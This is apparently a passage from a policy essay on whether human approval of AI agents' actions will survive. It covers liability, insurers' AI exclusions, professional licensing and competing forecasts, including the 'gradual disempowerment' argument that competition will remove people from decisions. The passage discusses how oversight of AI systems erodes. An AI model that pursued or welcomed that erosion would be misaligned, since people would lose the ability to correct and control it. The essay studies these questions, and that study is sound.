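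In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, removing the colleague who might have noticed that Vasquez had stopped watching. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job, but people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails.

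An office worker who approves an AI agent's commands could end up in a similar position. If she has 200 prompts to answer and each shows one line of code, she has little control over what she approves. Her signature is still worth more to her employer than the few cents it costs, because it lets the employer blame someone else when things go wrong. This kind of liability could keep human approval in place for a long time, even if it doesn't catch mistakes.

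The prospect of blame can still make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Accountability probably makes people more careful if they have the time, information and authority to refuse to sign off, and turns them into scapegoats if they don't.

### Insurers are mostly stepping back

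Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability coverage. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes three optional forms. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage, and that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests.

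Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'* finds that cyber insurance remains the most stable source of cover, while some insurers have added "absolute" AI exclusions to policies that protect directors or cover claims by employees.

An insurance exclusion for AI harm gives a firm that could pay its own losses more reason to check what its agents do, but the incentive is much weaker for a firm that one large claim would bankrupt. Human review may not restore coverage for either firm, because the general liability exclusions depend on whether the harm came from generative AI, not on whether somebody reviewed the output.

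There is one hint that human review might matter to insurers. Jeziorski (2026), in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, says insurers increasingly deny professional liability claims by citing clauses that exclude "unvetted" machine-learning decisions. He also advises firms to check whether human review is mandatory before they use an AI system's output. But he works for a broker, and this is advice to customers rather than an insurer's condition.

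Munich Re and several start-ups now sell separate insurance policies for AI, with limits from $2 million to $50 million. There is little evidence that these insurers demand human oversight. For *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Andrews interviewed Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy and belongs to an association of insurance advisers. He had begun to see insurers look for a human in the loop when firms use AI to communicate with clients, but he called the use of AI governance in underwriting "directional rather than formalized". Testudo, another new seller, promised that its policy would not involve invasive audits. The evidence is much stronger for bank bonds, where some insurers ask applicants directly whether two people approve a large transfer.

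Insurers may become stricter as claims accumulate. A lawyer whom Andrews quotes dates cyber insurance in any substantial form to about 20 years ago, and most cyber insurers required multi-factor login only by 2022. Insurers could easily add a question to their applications about who approves an agent's actions, and a false answer could void the policy after a loss, as the electronics manufacturer in Illinois discovered. But insurers want fewer claims, so they would have good reason to ask for an automated reviewer if it led to fewer claims than a human one.

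### No licence to lose

Unlike a pharmacist, an AI agent has no career that a licensing board can end, so professional norms can work only through the people who supervise it. Where those people are licensed, legislators have begun to rely on them. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 2025, lets only a licensed physician or other qualified clinician refuse insurance cover for care as medically unnecessary. Assembly Bill 1979, signed in 2026, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* reports that the state also barred lawyers from handing core work wholly to AI.

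Most programmers, payment clerks and office managers who supervise agents have no professional licence. They may still care about doing good work, but no licensing board will ask them why they approved something, and their employer can replace them if they take too long.

Norms are under strain even among people who know the risks well. In 2024 an international group of AI scientists agreed that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. Bodkin and colleagues compare this norm with a remark by the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also examine Anthropic's statement that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. Under Anthropic's definition of "leads", a person still supervises the work and approves the output, which formally meets the scientists' norm, but that person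 doesn't have to understand what they approve.

Private standards don't fill the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues point out that auditors for the standard check whether management processes exist, not what staff understand.

Governments could license the supervisors of powerful agents, as they license the operators of nuclear reactors. Bodkin and colleagues see a difficulty with this, because a reactor follows well-understood physical principles, while nobody can yet explain an AI system's behaviour by inspecting its code. That would limit what a licensing exam could test, but the exam could still check whether someone knew what an agent was allowed to do and how to stop it. Norms can also form without licences. Open-source developers have no licensing board, yet by one measure they were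 reviewing far more of their agents' code in early 2026 than in mid-2025.

### The case that ordinary institutions will cope

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that new methods may appear quickly, but organisations take decades to rebuild their work around them and move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Courts, regulators and professions therefore have time to adapt.

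Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to want control for commercial reasons, because an agent's mistakes can lose them money. They think a growing share of human work will consist of directing and supervising AI. People can do this without approving every action, by limiting what a system may access, monitoring it, auditing it and building in automatic cut-offs, much as engineers control other machines that are faster or stronger than they are.

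The older checkpoints give this view a good deal of support. Banks kept a second approver for large payments because the banks themselves would bear the losses. Regulators rejected flying with a single pilot during cruise when its advocates couldn't show that it was safe enough. Utah began by having a doctor review every prescription renewal, even in a programme designed to work without one. On this view, the loss of most permission prompts is ordinary progress, since people had stopped reading them.

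### The case that competition will remove people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues expect people to lose influence even if no AI system ever rebels. They argue that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because institutions depend on human participation. A firm needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions can run without most people and have less reason to respect their wishes.

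A firm that has a person approve each decision pays more and moves more slowly than a rival that doesn't, so competition forces it to drop the approval or shrink. The firms that gain can spend some of their money on getting the rules loosened, which makes it easier to remove people from more decisions. Each step may be sensible on its own, and none looks like a loss of control.

This view fits what happened to code review at the company that set an output target, the California act's loss of its coverage of hiring, and the pharmacy chains' campaign against minimum staffing in Nevada. It explains less well why airliners still have a second pilot, whom airlines have for decades had strong reasons to remove. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that no machine yet does a pilot's job well enough, so the requirement has hardly been tested against competitive pressure.

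### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Both positions assume that a rule requiring human oversight does at least some good. Ben Green (2022) disputes this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He compared 41 policies with research on how people work with algorithms, and concluded that people can't do most of what the policies expect of them and that the promise of a human overseer makes it easier for governments to adopt systems they should have rejected. For instance, a ban on "solely" automated decisions has little effect if a government can comply by adding a person who always agrees with the algorithm.

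Green proposes putting the burden on institutions instead. Before an agency used an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

One reply is that employers and agencies would often adopt the systems even without an oversight rule. ITPro cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said their firms had at least one tool for managing workers by algorithm. Repealing a weak oversight rule would leave those tools in place and a dismissed worker with no one to ask. California's act at least requires the employer to name a contact person.

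A second reply is that newer laws take account of the problem Green describes. California bans sole reliance and also requires corroboration. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed for effective oversight, so in principle a company could not sell one that nobody can oversee. How well this answers Green depends on which tests regulators choose, because his criticism would still apply if they settled for a checklist.

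### Volume and speed

In the Workday case, the company told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at issue. Spending 20 seconds reviewing each rejection would have taken about 6.1 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 3,000 people. That is affordable when spread over several years and many employers, but 20 seconds is too short to review an application fairly. A proper ten-minute review would take 30 times as long.

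Narayanan and Kapoor propose that people set the criteria, examine samples and look closely at unusual cases. Kulveit and colleagues have reason to doubt that this compromise would last, because whoever defines "unusual" can keep narrowing the definition. A bank could do the same with its definition of a risky loan, though Berg's bank widened its definition.

The two sides also disagree about how much time institutions have. Claude Code's normal setting changed from frequent prompts to almost none in under eight months, half as long as the EU's postponement of its main high-risk duties. That is some evidence against a slow transition, but AI spreads unusually easily in software because developers can undo most mistakes. Utah's practitioners, who can't undo most prescribing mistakes, were still authorising every renewal about three months after the launch.

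### If machines check better than people

People have argued for human approval largely because humans catch errors. That argument is weaker when a machine catches more, as Anthropic's classifier did in the company's experiment with paid testers. Regulators who care only about accidents should then accept the machine, as some states accepted technicians in place of pharmacists.

Narayanan and Kapoor see this as no great loss, provided people still decide what the machine may do and can switch it off. Kulveit and colleagues have a worry that better checking doesn't address. If human participation helps keep institutions responsive, even a flawless automated check removes some of that participation. A loan officer or a doctor can refuse to carry out a policy they object to, as Vasily Arkhipov refused to agree to fire a torpedo. A classifier might have stopped the torpedo too, but only if the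 people who configured it had wanted it to.

A society could therefore have good reason to keep a person involved in some decisions even if the decisions are less accurate as a result. It would have to state that reason openly, because a rule justified only by safety will not last once the machine is shown to be safer.

### Rivals abroad

A common rule removes a rival's advantage only if the rival has to follow it too. Rules that apply where a decision takes effect bind rivals fairly well. California's act covers employers in the state wherever their software comes from, and a foreign supplier has to meet Article 14 to sell a high-risk system in the EU. A warehouse in Fresno can't avoid reviewing a dismissal by moving to Nevada without also moving away from its customers.

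Required sign-off is harder to sustain when the work can be done in another country. If one country requires a person to review every change to a piece of software and another doesn't, a company can have the software written in the second country and sell it in the first. The buyer would have to insist on the review, and most buyers can't tell whether it took place. Countries could deal with a similar problem in aviation because a foreign airliner has to land, and the destination country can refuse it entry.

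Human sign-off is harder still to preserve when states compete, because no higher authority can impose a common rule on them. The Air Force could keep two officers in each launch centre because the second one hardly slowed a launch. A military that let AI agents act without approval might gain much more than a few seconds, and its rivals would find it difficult to verify a promise to keep requiring approval.
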